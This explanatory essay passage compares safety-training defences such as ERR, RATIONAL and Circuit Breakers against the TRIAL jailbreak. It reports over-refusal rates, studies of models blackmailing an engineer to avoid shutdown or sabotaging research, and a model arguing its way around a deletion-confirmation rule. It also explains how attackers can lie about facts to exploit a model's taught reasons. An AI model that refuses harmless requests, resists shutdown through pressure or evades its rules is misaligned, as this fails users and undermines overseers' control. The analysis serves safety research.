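Chua and colleagues also measured over-refusal and general ability. Here are the results for Llama 3.1 8B. RATIONAL is another published method, which trains the model to write out a safety assessment before it answers. XSTest, PHTest and FalseReject are sets of harmless requests that may sound harmful, and MMLU tests general knowledge:

| Version | TRIAL succeeds | XSTest refused | PHTest refused | FalseReject refused | MMLU score |
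|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 66% | 7% | 3% | 42% | 61% |
| RATIONAL | 3% | 25% | 77% | 88% | 41% |
| Circuit Breakers | 13% | 2% | 58% | 93% | 53% |
| ERR | 1% | 14% | 27% | 60% | 56% |
| ERR, trained on whole conversations | 0% | 4% | 3% | 19% | 51% |

RATIONAL shows that training a model to reason about safety can make it refuse almost everything that sounds dangerous. The trained model's score on general knowledge also fell by 20 points. The version of ERR trained on whole TRIAL conversations refused fewer harmless requests than the undefended model, but it lost 10 points on general knowledge. Mistral trained with ERR did slightly better on general knowledge, but its score on a programming test fell from 66% to 52%.

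In theory, ERR shouldn't reduce general ability, because a closed gate leaves the model unchanged. The losses suggest that the gate often opens at least slightly on harmless questions, or that the researchers set ε above zero. Counting refusals may also understate the problem, because someone whose harmless request opens the gate might get a discussion of ethics instead of help.

The results for Circuit Breakers show how misleading a single test of over-refusal can be. It refused 2% of XSTest, the lowest rate in the table, but 93% of FalseReject. Its training had included XSTest, as the guidelines paper had already noted. That paper measured over-refusal only with XSTest. The model handled 92% of the requests properly with the guidelines method and 95% without it, but we can't assume the drop would be as small on the harder sets. The method doesn't seem to reduce capability much, since the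 average score on five tests of mathematics, programming and tool use was 2 to 3 points higher than with refusal training.

Larger models may not face such a harsh trade-off. Chua and colleagues argue from ERR's success that targeted training matters more than scale. But in their own tests, TRIAL succeeded against Kimi K2 Thinking only 6% of the time. The model also refused none of the harmless requests in XSTest or FalseReject, and scored 76% on general knowledge. Its overall record was better than that of any defended Llama model, although Kimi's developers may have put a lot of work into safety training too.

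Patching one attack can also leave others open. The guidelines researchers noticed that most of the successful automated rewrites involved invented roles or scenarios, so they wrote a guideline about these and put it before every request. The attack's success rate fell from 68% to 14% for the reasoning-trained 8B model and from 58% to 4% for the 70B one. The same guideline didn't help the 8B model trained only on refusals and barely helped its 70B counterpart, so reasoning training seems to make a model easier to patch. But the researchers wrote the guideline after studying the attack, then tested it against the same attack without letting the attacker adapt. The low rates are therefore little evidence of how well the guideline would hold up against an attacker who avoided roles and scenarios.

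A patch can also hide a problem. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied cases where Anthropic's models, acting as agents in fictional scenarios, did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on similar scenarios brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but the model still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike the training examples. The researchers warn that this kind of training makes bad behaviour harder to detect without reducing it much. These experiments show that patches can leave weaknesses behind, but not that they create new ones.

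### Fixed rules or taught reasons

Deliberative alignment teaches a model the rules, but a developer can also teach it the reasons for them. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes two broad ways to guide a model: giving it clear rules and decision procedures, or cultivating good judgement. Anthropic mostly chooses judgement, and hopes Claude will understand its situation well enough to work out the rules for itself. The company still sets some hard constraints that Claude must never break, but it explains its reasoning for those too. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to "apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules" to cope with new situations.

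OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its "formal framework for model behavior". The company has one because it believes AI systems need clear public standards for how they should behave as they become more capable and widely used.

The homework assistant shows the strengths and weaknesses of fixed rules and taught reasons. Suppose its only rule is never to give out the quiz answers before Friday. The rule may not stop a pupil who asks it to confirm guesses one at a time until only the right ones are left, because he hasn't asked for the answers. An assistant that knows the rule is there to keep the quiz fair can see that this is cheating. Now suppose another pupil says the teacher has cancelled the quiz. The rule still forbids giving her the answers, but the reason for it no longer applies if she is telling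 the truth. An assistant that understands the reason can help her in that case, but this also means she can fool it by lying.

An attacker can therefore use the reason a model was taught to work out which fact to lie about. This matters most when the answer should depend on facts about the user, such as whether a security tester owns the server. When a request is so dangerous that nobody should get help with it, no fact about the user should change the answer, so using a fixed rule sacrifices little. Anthropic's combination of general judgement with a few hard constraints fits this reasoning fairly well.

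Models can also argue their way around fixed rules, because they still have to interpret them. Claude Opus 5, for example, reasoned its way around a clear rule about confirming deletions. A model that understood that the rule was meant to prevent unwanted deletions might have asked first. Only rules enforced by external safeguards, such as permission limits, don't depend on the model's reasoning.

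Kutasov and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test. They tempted Claude Sonnet 4 to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it originally misbehaved 22% of the time. Training one version on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting a similar temptation lowered the rate only to 15%. For another version, they had the assistant write the examples under instructions to think about its ethical obligations, then removed the instructions, much as OpenAI removes its policies. The assistant still behaved correctly in these examples but also explained its behaviour, and the rate fell to about 3%. They repeated some of the measurements with equal numbers of examples and got similar results.

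The researchers also trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. The assistant itself faces no temptation in these conversations, so they look very different from the test. Even so, 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test, and brought the rate down to about 1%. The result depended on the quality of the explanations. When the researchers left out the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19%.

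This is good evidence that teaching a model reasons carries over to new situations better than showing it only examples of correct behaviour. But the researchers compared examples with and without explanations, not explanations with explicit rules. The explanations were also part of the visible answers, because the researchers had switched off the chain of thought in the training examples. And nobody tried to argue the model into misbehaving. Kutasov and colleagues think it is sensible to train directly on the attack when the problem is narrow, such as a specific jailbreak.

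The advice conversations also resemble the opening of a TRIAL attack. Training on honest dilemmas might teach a model to notice when one option is a request for harmful instructions, or it might make the model more likely to accept an attacker's version of the facts. To find out, a developer could train one copy of a model on rules alone and another on the same rules with their reasons, then let an attacker adapt its pretexts and moral arguments to each.
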